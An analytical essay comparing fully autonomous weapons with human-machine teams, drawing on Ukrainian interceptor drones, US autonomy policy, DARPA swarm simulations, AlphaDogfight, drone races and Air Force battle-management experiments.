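# Autonomous weapons against human-machine teams: speed, deception and the evidence from spoofing

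## What is being compared, and how a machine engagement works

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, points out that armed forces have fielded weapons that choose their own targets and fire on them for about half a century. Most of these weapons exist to stop missiles and aircraft that arrive faster than a crew can deal with them. Cheap drones and image-recognition software have now extended their use to much more of the fighting. An autonomous system is a weapon or software agent that, once someone has started it, selects and engages targets without a person's decision on each one. In a human-machine team, a person approves, vetoes or directs the machine's actions during the fight. It is an open question which of the two wins when they fight each other. An autonomous system acts faster than a person and does not depend on a radio link to a human controller, which an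 enemy can cut, but an enemy may be able to fool it in ways that a person would notice.

### One interception, step by step

In 2026 a Ukrainian unit in the Kharkiv region tested a new interceptor drone in combat against Shahed-type drones, the long-range one-way attack aircraft that Russia launches in large numbers. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Autonomous Technology to Hunt Down Shahed Drones* (2026) names the maker as MaXon Systems and the unit as part of the 12th Special Forces Group. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Next-generation interceptors* that the technology automates 95 per cent of the cycle from launch to kill. The operator watches the tracks live, selects a target and gives the command to engage. The system then guides the drone to the target, identifies it, tracks it and strikes. The ministry does not explain what the 95 per cent measures, which could be steps, time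 or workload. The figure is also a poor guide to who decides, because the operator's small share includes choosing the target.

The sequence begins with navigation. The drone must know its position and reach the right part of the sky, usually with the help of satellite signals or directions from the ground, and Russian forces jam both. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a fallback in which the operator steers the drone to the area where the target should be, and the drone searches by itself if contact then fails.

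Detection means registering that something is there, and classification means identifying what it is and whose. The Dutch company Intelic tested both at the end of September 2026. As LB.ua reported in *Нідерландська Intelic випробувала ШІ-систему перехоплення дронів і впроваджує її в Україні* (2026), a radar picked up a simulated attacker, and Intelic's software merged data from several radars, sensors and cameras to class it as hostile. A reconnaissance drone with image recognition then confirmed that it was an enemy drone. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that image-recognition software matches the camera's picture against examples loaded earlier and does not understand the situation as an operator does. The Ukrainian company SkyFall trained its interceptor on more than 10,000 videos of real Shahed interceptions, according to DroneXL (2026). That should make it good at recognising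 Shaheds that look like past ones.

The next step is the decision to engage a particular target with a particular weapon. A person made that decision both near Kharkiv and in Intelic's test, though Intelic's founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, said the whole process could run without one. The step after that is action. On the LITAVR, another Ukrainian interceptor, the system highlights a target at up to about 2 kilometres, the operator confirms it by eye and presses a button, and the drone flies at it unaided. The pilot can still adjust thrust or detonate the drone by remote control, according to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*.

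Last, a person or a machine has to assess whether the target fell and whether to send another interceptor. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council puts the mission success rate of interceptor drones at over 60 per cent, so nearly four missions in ten could end without a kill. If each interceptor has a 60 per cent chance and misses are independent of one another, sending two at every target raises the chance of a kill to 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent. Independence is an optimistic assumption when the enemy is trying to deceive, because whatever misleads one interceptor will probably mislead the next one with the same software.

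Latency is the time from a sensor's detection of a target to the action against it. Anika Kempter, a senior software engineer at Intelic, said that in Ukraine human communication can take several minutes between the detection of a drone and the attempt to shoot it down. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres a minute. Kempter's figure deserves some caution because her company sells a product to reduce this delay. The delay she described comes from people passing information to one another, so software that puts the track straight onto an operator's screen could save much of that time and leave the operator in place, as Intelic's own test did. Against jet-powered drones, Korthals Altes said, a soldier sometimes has only a few seconds to decide. The operator's own reaction time is then a large part of the delay.

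A separate problem is saturation, which happens when targets arrive faster than an operator or weapon can handle them. Defence Blog, in *Ukraine crosses new line*, called this a matter of arithmetic. Suppose each target takes 20 seconds of an operator's attention and stays within reach for two minutes. One operator can then deal with six, and if seven arrive together, the seventh gets through, however good the operator's judgement. Automating the flight to the target, as MaXon has done, reduces the time the operator spends on each target and so raises the limit, but there is still a limit as long as a person picks every target.

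### Where a person can stand

Specialists describe a person's role by its place relative to a decision loop. With a person in the loop, the weapon waits for approval of each engagement, as the Kharkiv interceptor does. A person on the loop can stop an engagement but need not approve it. A person out of the loop has no role after launch.

Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that defends warships at close range, is a common example of a weapon with a person on the loop. *Hyperwar* (Steel, 2021) describes an autonomous mode in which the gun selects targets by radar, analyses the threat and fires independently. Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, and Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, can also engage under defined conditions without anyone pulling the trigger for each shot. Harpy, an Israeli drone dating from the early 1990s, finds enemy radar transmitters and attacks them, so its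 users exercise their control before launch, when they choose where and when to send it. Limits set in advance can be fairly specific. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that chose its own target and bombed it, but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Engineers are furthest from the fight and influence it only through code, training footage and test results. Every system has people in this role, and in the extreme case they are the only people involved.

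The weapons analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz classify a human as out of the loop when he or she cannot observe and correct the machine in time, and Americans for Responsible Innovation adopts their scheme. By that standard, a supervisor whom the manual describes as on the loop may be out of it in practice. The operator in one of the 2003 Patriot accidents had less than ten seconds.

"Autonomous" and "team" are therefore the ends of a range, and one weapon can be at different points on it for different functions. The LITAVR steers itself while its pilot controls thrust and detonation. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, describes a weapon that is harder to classify, the Altius drone made by the US company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the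 company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Which of these three descriptions fits the drone depends on what its users permit it to do.

Official terms divide the range differently. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition covers weapons whose operators can override them, so a Phalanx with an alert crew is autonomous under the directive even though the crew and the gun also form a human-machine team. A claim that "autonomous weapons" won or lost a contest may therefore be about a human-machine team.

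The directive's other main class, semi-autonomous weapons, engages only targets that an operator has selected. It includes "fire and forget" missiles, whose users rely on tactics to ensure that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The seeker is the sensor and processor that steer a weapon to its target. With weapons in this class, the machine can still engage something the operator did not choose. The Kharkiv drone identifies its target by itself after the operator has picked it, so if another object fills the camera at that moment, the drone may strike that object instead.

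US policy does not require a person in the loop. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) set out to correct the common belief that it does. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and exempts some supervised weapons from senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed vessels against saturation attacks or attacks that leave little time to respond. The definitions above come from the 2023 text. President Trump ordered a revision by early September 2026, according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS).

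Outsiders often cannot tell how autonomously a weapon was operating when it fired. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against convoys and retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this. Ukrainian intelligence has called Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, an autonomous munition, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. However, a weapon's ability to select targets is weak evidence of whether it or an operator chose the target in a particular attack.

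### Jamming, deception and plain error

The Department of Defense defines failure to include human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks and situations nobody anticipated. A single list makes sense for a buyer who wants reliable weapons, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to keep a person in the fight, because some of these causes are reasons to keep one and others are reasons not to.

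Jamming overwhelms a signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable. If it cuts the control link, a remote operator loses contact and the weapon must carry on alone or abort. This is a reason for autonomy, but not for removing a supervisor who sits in the same ship as the gun and is connected to it by cable. If jamming makes a radar unusable, an autonomous weapon and a human-machine team that both depend on it are equally affected.

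Spoofing feeds a system a false signal or scene that it treats as real, so the weapon keeps working but acts on wrong information. A person can help only if they have an independent source to check against. An operator whose map uses the same false position signal is likely to approve the same mistake.

A decoy is a physical object or emission that its makers want the enemy to mistake for a real target. Decoys fooled people long before learned classifiers existed, so a decoy that fools a machine is not by itself evidence that a human-machine team would do better. For that, we would need to know whether a person with the same picture would have held fire. Decoys also use up time. Ukraine's council says that downing a Shahed with an interceptor drone costs over 25 times less than doing it with a Western air defence missile. At that price a defender may well accept wasting an interceptor on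 a decoy, but losing 20 seconds of an operator's attention during a mass attack could let a real drone through.

Software intrusion alters the system itself. An enemy may break into it in the field, corrupt it through a supplier, or tamper with the training data so that the model misreads a class of objects. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that neither the operator nor the system could detect poisoned training data in real time. An intruder who can change the list of targets may also be able to change what the operator's screen shows. The risk of intrusion is therefore mainly a reason to secure the software and to provide a way of stopping the weapon that does not depend on the compromised part.

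A system can make mistakes even when no enemy is trying to deceive it. When Americans used Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system, to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion, it was of little use because its training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan. Its developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. Better data can fix that kind of fault, but the fix reveals little about how the system would perform against someone trying to mislead it. People make errors too. Scharre notes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that humans were in the loop when Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

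### The two arguments and a fair test

Advocates of taking people out of the decision to fire argue that the side that waits for human approval will lose. They say machines can sense, choose and fire faster than people, swarms will bring more targets than a crew can judge, and an enemy can cut the link to a remote operator. The retired general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain took this argument furthest with the idea of "hyperwar", a conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent.

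The case for keeping people involved depends on the opponent being able to experiment. If a machine responds predictably, an enemy can look for an input that makes it fail and then use that input against every copy. A person with information the machine lacks may spot the trick, but involving a person adds some delay.

These positions share most of their premises. Scharre expects swarms to overwhelm people's ability to respond and enemies to plant false data in the environment "like cognitive land mines". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement by law, observes that autonomy is most valuable where speed is high and communication links are down, the same conditions in which nobody can stop a mistake. The dispute is largely over how often deception works, how often people catch it, and how much the enemy gains while people check.

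A fair test would give the machine-only side and the human-machine team the same equipment and the same task, such as defending one position against equal numbers of attackers. It would score both in the same way for attackers that get through, interceptors wasted and friendly aircraft hit. A drone like the Altius would work, since its users can run it with or without approving each target and change nothing else. If the team's human operator gets an extra camera, the machine-only side's software should get the feed too, because otherwise the camera could account for a difference in results.

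In a test, the opponent must be free to deceive and to learn from what fails. The Department of Defense already wants assurance that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The opponent should also be free to jam links and attack in numbers. A test that allows only decoys will tend to overstate how well the human-machine team performs, and one that allows only mass and speed will overstate how well the autonomous weapon performs.

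The comparison would also need about 350 engagements per side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 70 per cent success, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. None of the Ukrainian or Dutch trials described here meets these conditions. Intelic's interceptor faced a simulated target, and a person decided to launch. SkyFall claims dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November 2025, but a count of hits alone doesn't give a success rate. The Kharkiv drone faced a real enemy, but there was no machine-only version to compare it with. A shortage of hardware need not prevent such a test, at least for interceptor drones, since Ukraine built 100,000 of them in a year.

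## Why speed should favour machines acting alone

In 2019 Robert Work, who had been the Pentagon's second most senior official under Presidents Obama and Trump, asked at what point the human becomes "an impediment" in a war fought at machine speed. He told the Center for Public Integrity that people cannot keep up, "so you've got to delegate to machines." The Center's article compared a human reaction time of about a quarter of a second with a test in which a computer tried to identify the objects in 1.2 million pictures in 90 seconds, or 0.000075 seconds a picture. The computer got 58 per cent right. Recognition has since improved enough for interceptor drones to home in on Shaheds in combat. The timing is harder to interpret, because it is an average over a huge batch, while a weapon has to wait for the result on one particular picture. The quarter-second figure also understates the time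 a person needs. A batter can react to a baseball that fast, but judging whether a radar track is hostile takes longer.

John Allen and Amir Husain set out the theory in "On Hyperwar", published in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, according to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017). They start from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe how a combatant fights. In hyperwar, machines run nearly all of that loop. They stress concurrency as well as speed, with people giving broad instructions and machines making thousands of individual decisions at the same time.

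Husain, in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, illustrates this with a battlefield divided into a grid. For each cell, software compares the strength of the two sides and looks for the smallest movement of its own forces that would do the enemy the most damage. No commander could follow thousands of these calculations as they changed. Husain concludes that a small, mobile force under AI control could always outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional one at critical points, and that an enemy with a slower loop could not respond. He does not test whether this would always hold, and the method depends on knowing where the enemy's forces are. He founded and ran SparkCognition, a company that worked on AI for air combat, so he had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

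General John Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, made a narrower argument in April 2021. He described a swarm of a hundred drones, some armed and others sensing or jamming, and asked whether a person could choose which to engage and then make "100 individual engagement decisions". Asia Times reported him as saying that once the swarm is three kilometres away, a commander will not have 30 seconds to discuss it around a map. A drone flying at 360 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in 30 seconds.

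Murray was talking about machines shooting at machines. He wanted a person in the decision when the target is a human being, as Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021) reported. That is stricter than US policy. He also thought machines could be more accurate than people. The Army used to consider a tank gunner ready for battle if he recognised 80 per cent of the vehicles on a set of flash cards, and Murray said experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent. He did not describe the test behind that figure, so it is hard to know whether any of the vehicles were disguised.

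### Where the seconds go

The time a side gains by removing the person depends on how much of the delay the person causes. Some evidence comes from Project Convergence, a US Army demonstration in the desert in 2020. Officials claimed to have cut the time between collecting sensor data and ordering a weapon to engage from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020). The US Army gives a figure of 32 seconds for Firestorm, the software that passed targets to the most suitable weapon.

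A person still approved every order before it went to the guns. If the officials' figures are right, the Army cut the delay by about 98 per cent with a human still involved, and removing that person could have saved at most another 20 seconds. The result depended on network quality and the number of relays the data passed through. Janes reported that after a series of misfires at the event, people there began to ask whether the network was at fault.

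The Army measured time only until the weapon received its order, but a defender also has to count the time the weapon takes to reach the target. The time budget below uses round numbers for illustration and does not describe any particular weapon.

| Stage | Machine alone | Person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor detects the target and software forms a track | 2 s | 2 s |
| Software classifies the target | 1 s | 1 s |
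| Picture goes to the operator and the order comes back | none | 2 s |
| Decision | close to 0 s | 5 s |
| Interceptor flies 2 km at 100 metres a second | 20 s | 20 s |
| Total | 23 s | 30 s |

Here the person adds 7 seconds to a 23-second process. An attacking drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour gets 350 metres closer in those 7 seconds. A defender who detects the drone 10 kilometres away can probably accept that delay.

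With a weapon that reaches its target almost instantly, the totals fall to 3 seconds and 10 seconds, and the human now accounts for most of the delay. The Phalanx naval gun begins tracking threats about two miles out. A missile flying at roughly the speed of sound covers that distance in under ten seconds, so a crew that needed ten seconds to approve each shot would be too late. The advocates' case is strongest in engagements like this, and navies accepted it decades ago.

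### Two illustrations: a duel and a mass attack

Robert Marks, an engineer and the author of *The Case for Killer Robots*, compares a fight between swarms to a shoot-out between gunslingers, in which whoever draws faster wins. He told Mind Matters that drones in such a fight would need to react within milliseconds.

Suppose a machine and a human-machine team detect each other at the same moment. Each takes a random time to decide, with an exponential distribution, and the mean is 2 seconds for the machine and 8 seconds for the team. The machine therefore acts at an average rate of 1/2 per second and the team at 1/8. At any moment when neither has acted, the machine is four times as likely as the team to act next, so the probability that it acts first is

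(1/2) / ((1/2) + (1/8)) = 0.8.

This illustration assumes that the two decision times are independent, that both sides have correctly recognised an enemy, and that the first to act wins, which means that shots arrive instantly and never miss. The exponential distribution helps the slower side because it allows for very quick decisions, even though a person needs a moment to look at the screen. If the machine always took exactly 2 seconds and the team exactly 8, the machine would win every time.

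Human review also limits how many targets can be stopped. If 40 targets arrive in 60 seconds and an operator needs 5 seconds to review each one, the operator can review only 12. If the weapons wait for approval, the other 28 get through. The example assumes one operator who never pauses, a separate decision for every target, and no time to deal with any target after the minute ends.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed the same 5 seconds as the legal minimum time for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It would exempt time-critical defensive systems, so even a group campaigning for human involvement does not insist on it in a case like this one.

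Forty reviews take 200 seconds of work, so four operators could finish them within the minute if they divided the targets without overlap. Murray's hundred drones would need nine operators. The defender could also approve targets in groups. Paul Scharre asked in Wired in 2021 whether a person who decides to engage a swarm must select each drone individually. In groups of five, the 40 targets would need eight reviews. If each review still took 5 seconds, one operator would finish in 40 seconds but would have only one second to consider each target.

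### DARPA's simulated swarms

Advocates can also point to US military simulations from System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), a programme run by the Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's *SESU* describes a unit of 200 to 300 soldiers who use many cheap autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles against a much larger enemy. In the simulations, real soldiers commanded simulated robots that could organise themselves, recognise threats and attack them. Someone who worked on the programme told an Army conference in 2020 that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them", according to Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* (2020).

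The speaker said that to get approval, the robot transmits an image of the target, a person looks at it, and the robot waits for the person to press a button. He called this "an eternity at machine speed" and said that slowing the AI to human speed would mean losing. Breaking Defense added that approval depends on a working network, and that a robot following human instructions will only use tactics people have thought of. Other researchers at the conference had watched AI find surprising tactics in simulated battles. That is a reason to let software explore plans, but people could still approve the best ones before a fight.

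Everything public about the soldiers' interruptions comes from this one speaker, whom reporters could not name under the conference rules. He did not say how many interruptions there were, and he gave no figures for response times or losses. DARPA lists the programme as complete but reports no results on its page. The original article quotes the speaker's prediction that "we're going to lose". Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* went further and reported that units with more human involvement lost to units with less, a result the original article does not contain.

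The simulations also left out most of the situations in which a person might be useful. According to Breaking Defense, AI could do the job only because the simulated environment was radically simpler than a real battlefield. When a simulation assumes that the AI recognises things correctly, an operator has few mistakes to catch, so almost any interruption will look like wasted time. It would help to know why the soldiers interrupted. If they were correcting bad choices, the delay may have been worthwhile, but if they were just nervous, better training might have reduced the problem.

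DARPA's physical exercises had a similar weakness. In August 2020 several dozen drones and ground robots searched a group of buildings south of Seattle for simulated terrorists. Timothy Chung, who ran the project, told Wired that when attacks come from several directions the systems can do better without human intervention, because people react too slowly. He spoke on the record but, again, there were no published figures. The robots identified beacons representing enemy fighters, which is much easier than recognising people who are trying to hide. Chung acknowledged that the project was based on the assumption that recognition would eventually become reliable enough to trust.

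### When speed matters less

Deciding faster helps the machine much less in the duel if shots take time to arrive. Suppose each side's weapon flies for 20 seconds and keeps going even if its launcher is destroyed. The machine then escapes a return shot only if its own shot lands before the team has fired, which has a probability of 0.8 × e^(−20/8), or about 7 per cent. In nearly all the other cases both sides fire, because the machine decides only 6 seconds sooner and the team has another 20 seconds in which to shoot back.

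Hidden targets matter too, because neither side can start deciding until it detects the other. If the team sees the machine first, it can start deciding before the machine does. In the duel, a head start of about 3.8 seconds makes the odds even, and a better sensor or a quieter radio could provide far more than that. Murray himself told the 2021 conference that deciding first is only part of the advantage. AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority* reported him saying that it lies in being able "to sense first, to understand first, to decide first".

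Ammunition can also limit how many targets a defender can engage. If the defender facing 40 targets has 12 interceptors, one operator can review as many targets as the defender can shoot at. Software could still help by finding the 12 most dangerous targets, since an operator who takes them in the order they appear may fire interceptors at harmless ones.

Finally, people can make some decisions before contact. C-RAM, the land-based gun derived from Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, fires on a radar detection under rules that people set beforehand. Murray said that it stops when it detects a conflict in its radar picture and resumes when the conflict clears. Patriot crews make a similar choice when they leave the system in automatic mode. Deciding beforehand removes the delay, but the weapon then acts autonomously during the fight, so advocates of autonomy can reasonably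 count it as support for their view. The people who set the rules also have to anticipate what the weapon will encounter. Breaking Defense blames automatic mode for the 2003 Patriot accidents, which killed three US and British pilots, although Scharre considers people to have been in the loop.

The 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark shows that most of the available time can come before the last few seconds. In the timeline published by Station HYPO, a naval history blog, another US ship passed Stark the track of an Iraqi Mirage at 20:00. At 21:02 the aircraft locked its radar on Stark, and a radar operator asked permission to warn the pilot. The officer responsible for the ship's defence told him to wait. Three minutes later the team missed the aircraft's turn towards them, and at 21:07 the pilot launched the first missile, two minutes before impact. A faster decision to fire would have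 helped only in those last two minutes. During the previous hour the crew needed someone, or some software, to identify what the aircraft was doing and decide what would count as hostile.

### The opponent can force the pace

An attacker can leave defenders too little time to review every target. If the attacker knows that one operator can review 12 targets a minute, it can send 13. If the defender adds a second operator, the attacker can send more drones. Which side has to stop first depends on what drones and trained operators cost.

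The duel produces a similar pressure. Two human-machine teams that each take 8 seconds on average are equally likely to win. If one side automates and cuts its average to 2 seconds, the other side's chance of winning falls to 20 per cent. The slower side can get back to 50 per cent by automating too, but then both sides have removed their people and neither has gained anything. A country could therefore dislike autonomous weapons and still adopt them because it expects its enemy to.

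Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a similar argument to the AI company Anthropic when they negotiated over military use of its models. The examples he gave Pirate Wires were an attack by hundreds of drones on a base where everyone is asleep, and a barrage of hypersonic missiles that leaves 90 seconds to act. By his account, Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for such cases, but he wanted general permission because he could not predict every future use. Anthropic resisted, arguing that today's leading systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to SecurityWeek.

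Michael's example of the sleeping base is stronger than his example of the missiles. Nobody at the base is available to approve a shot, so only a weapon authorised in advance to fire would help. In the missile example, ninety seconds is enough for 18 reviews of 5 seconds each, so whether a person could keep up depends on how many missiles there are and how long the interceptors take to reach them.

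Some opponents of autonomous weapons expect the same pressure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, said human oversight would "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war". Peter Singer, a specialist on robotics in warfare, gave the precedent of the United States, which objected to Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War but used it against Japan after Pearl Harbor. Russell would allow full autonomy in only a few large-scale systems and ban it in anti-personnel weapons, which is fairly close to Murray's own position.

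## What contests between machines, people and mixed teams have shown

Nobody published scores from the SESU battles, in which soldiers kept interrupting their simulated robots, but scores exist for other contests, including simulated dogfights, drone races, planning exercises and hacking competitions. The machine did very well in most of these, but few of them set a machine acting alone against a human-machine team.

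### Dogfights, simulated and flown

In 2019 and 2020 DARPA paid for AlphaDogfight, a tournament in which software flew a simulated F-16 fighter against one other F-16 at close range. Eight teams entered, from small companies to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the tournament and supplied practice opponents of increasing skill. The simplest flew straight and level. The most advanced was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts towards whatever earns more reward. This opponent trained against stored copies of its earlier versions and met the stronger copies more often. The simulation ran much faster than real time, so the software could fight far more often than any pilot could.

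At the finals in August 2020, Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Aurora 17 to 2 and then Lockheed Martin 16 to 4. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Heron's program against other software. The program then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. It won all five fights, which began from neutral positions.

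Most of these fights ended quickly. Heron's program fired accurately as the two aircraft first approached nose to nose, a difficult shot that fighter pilots rarely take. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade this shot. In the last fight he survived longer by climbing and diving sharply, but he never fired a shot.

The organisers tried to give both sides the same information. Banger's virtual-reality headset showed the enemy aircraft's range, relative altitude and closing speed, along with an enlarged image of it. But DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the contest. The software received the true position and motion of both aircraft directly from the simulation. It had no radar or camera that could be wrong, so Banger could feint with his aircraft but could not feed the program false information.

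Five fights against one pilot is a small sample. A program with only a 55 per cent chance of winning each fight would win all five about one time in 20. The pilot never got a shot, which is better evidence of Heron's advantage than the score. The contest gives good reason to think that software can out-aim and outfly an expert in a simulated gunfight when its information is perfect. No mixed team took part, although DARPA intended the contest as preparation for a programme that would pair pilots with software.

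That programme, Air Combat Evolution, moved the software into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for flight tests. The first flights used simulated enemies and weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Engineers made over 100,000 line changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

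Software then flew the X-62A against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, with a safety pilot in the X-62A's cockpit. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these flights as the first such tests in the air. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials called the results impressive but withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds. The flights are good evidence that software can control a fighter safely near another aircraft, but without the win-loss record they don't show how well it fights compared with a human pilot.

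In April 2026 the X-62A began to use a live infrared sensor. Software steering by the sensor's data intercepted a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that earlier tests usually gave the software simulated sensor data so that engineers could study one problem at a time, whereas real data is noisy and incomplete. Lockheed, which sells the sensor and wrote the software, did not say how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape or released decoys, so the flights can only be treated as demonstrations with a cooperative target. Unlike AlphaDogfight, however, they used a live sensor that an opponent could try to deceive.

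According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, mock dogfights within visual range are now routine for such software, and DARPA's next aim is combat at longer distances. At those distances, each side depends entirely on its sensors to find and identify the other. Much research still leaves out this problem. For example, in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained teams of simulated aircraft that fly at a constant altitude, fight at close range and have perfect information.

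### Drone races

People and machines have raced real drones against each other. Human pilots usually steer the drone through gates while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that flew the course using only its onboard camera and motion sensor. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track.

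Swift and the pilots had similar but not identical information. Swift's motion sensor gave it data the pilots lacked, while the pilots' video refreshed four times as often as Swift's camera. Swift responded to what it sensed in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. It still lost ten races, two because the human pilot was faster and eight because it hit a gate or the other drone.

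In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a race between autonomous drones in Abu Dhabi and then beat three former world champions in a knockout event. It used a single forward-facing camera and reached nearly 96 kilometres an hour. In both contests the machine trained for a known kind of course, and nobody moved a gate, painted a false one or shone a light into the camera. Swift's developers warned that it could fail if the lighting differed from what it had trained on. A race also requires no judgement about whom to attack, so a supervisor would have little to contribute.

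### Software that proposes battle plans

The US Air Force has tested a slower kind of decision in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software companies spend two weeks in Las Vegas writing tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. Each tool handles one part of the job.

In the first experiment, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a scenario with their normal tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. Breaking Defense reported a "seven-fold" acceleration in decision-making in *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Because the crews always used their normal tools first, some of the gain may have come from practice.

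DASH-2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said the software took roughly eight seconds to generate courses of action, which are proposed plans covering forces, weapons, timing and routes, while the operators took 16 minutes. The software produced ten courses of action and the operators produced three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

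Some of the ten plans would not have worked. Claude gave the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He blamed such errors partly on the short development time and expected later versions to take factors like weather into account. Until then, he said, a person would have to check that each plan would work.

Other officials gave different figures. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said the machines were "sixteen-fold faster", but going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain. He also spoke of a thirty-fold increase, although ten plans is only a little over three times as many as three. Both of his figures appear in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, where one battle manager put the unaided time at about ten minutes. The officials may have been describing different tools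 or different runs. In every account the software was much faster, but none of the ratios is precise enough to use in a calculation.

Ohlund said the software made errors about as often as people did. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 per cent of the time, and he estimated that a single correction would have raised this to over 90 per cent.

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, with about three minutes to choose among them. An operator who spent five seconds on each solution would need 25 minutes per problem. In practice, the operator has to rely on the software's ranking and check only the top few. If someone corrupted the ranking, the operator might never see the better plans.

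DASH-2's final demonstrations compared people working alone with mixed teams, in which people used the software, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. There was no machine-only side. The eight-second figure measures only how long the software took to make suggestions. It would be more useful to know how long a mixed team needed to read them, reject the bad ones and settle on a plan, but the Air Force has not published that time.

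### The 97 per cent and the 48 per cent

The result that most favours machines comes from DASH-3, in September 2025. American, Canadian and British personnel and tools from six companies worked on the same kinds of problem, such as planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged, or protecting a disabled Navy ship. The Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the people's. The people took about 19 minutes and the software less than one, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an account by Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer.

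Ohlund gave reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and cyber operations, while most participants had trained for air operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The real networks and weapons data are classified, so everyone used unclassified substitutes.

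Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Under time pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it. The software did not, but before the experiment the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a war, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the information changed.

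Comparing the best of six tools with people's overall performance also overstates the machines' advantage. If all six tools had a true success rate of 90 per cent and each wrote 30 plans, the highest score among them would average about 96 per cent through luck alone. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but it is a reason not to expect 97 per cent next time. The Air Force has not published how many plans it judged or how the other tools scored.

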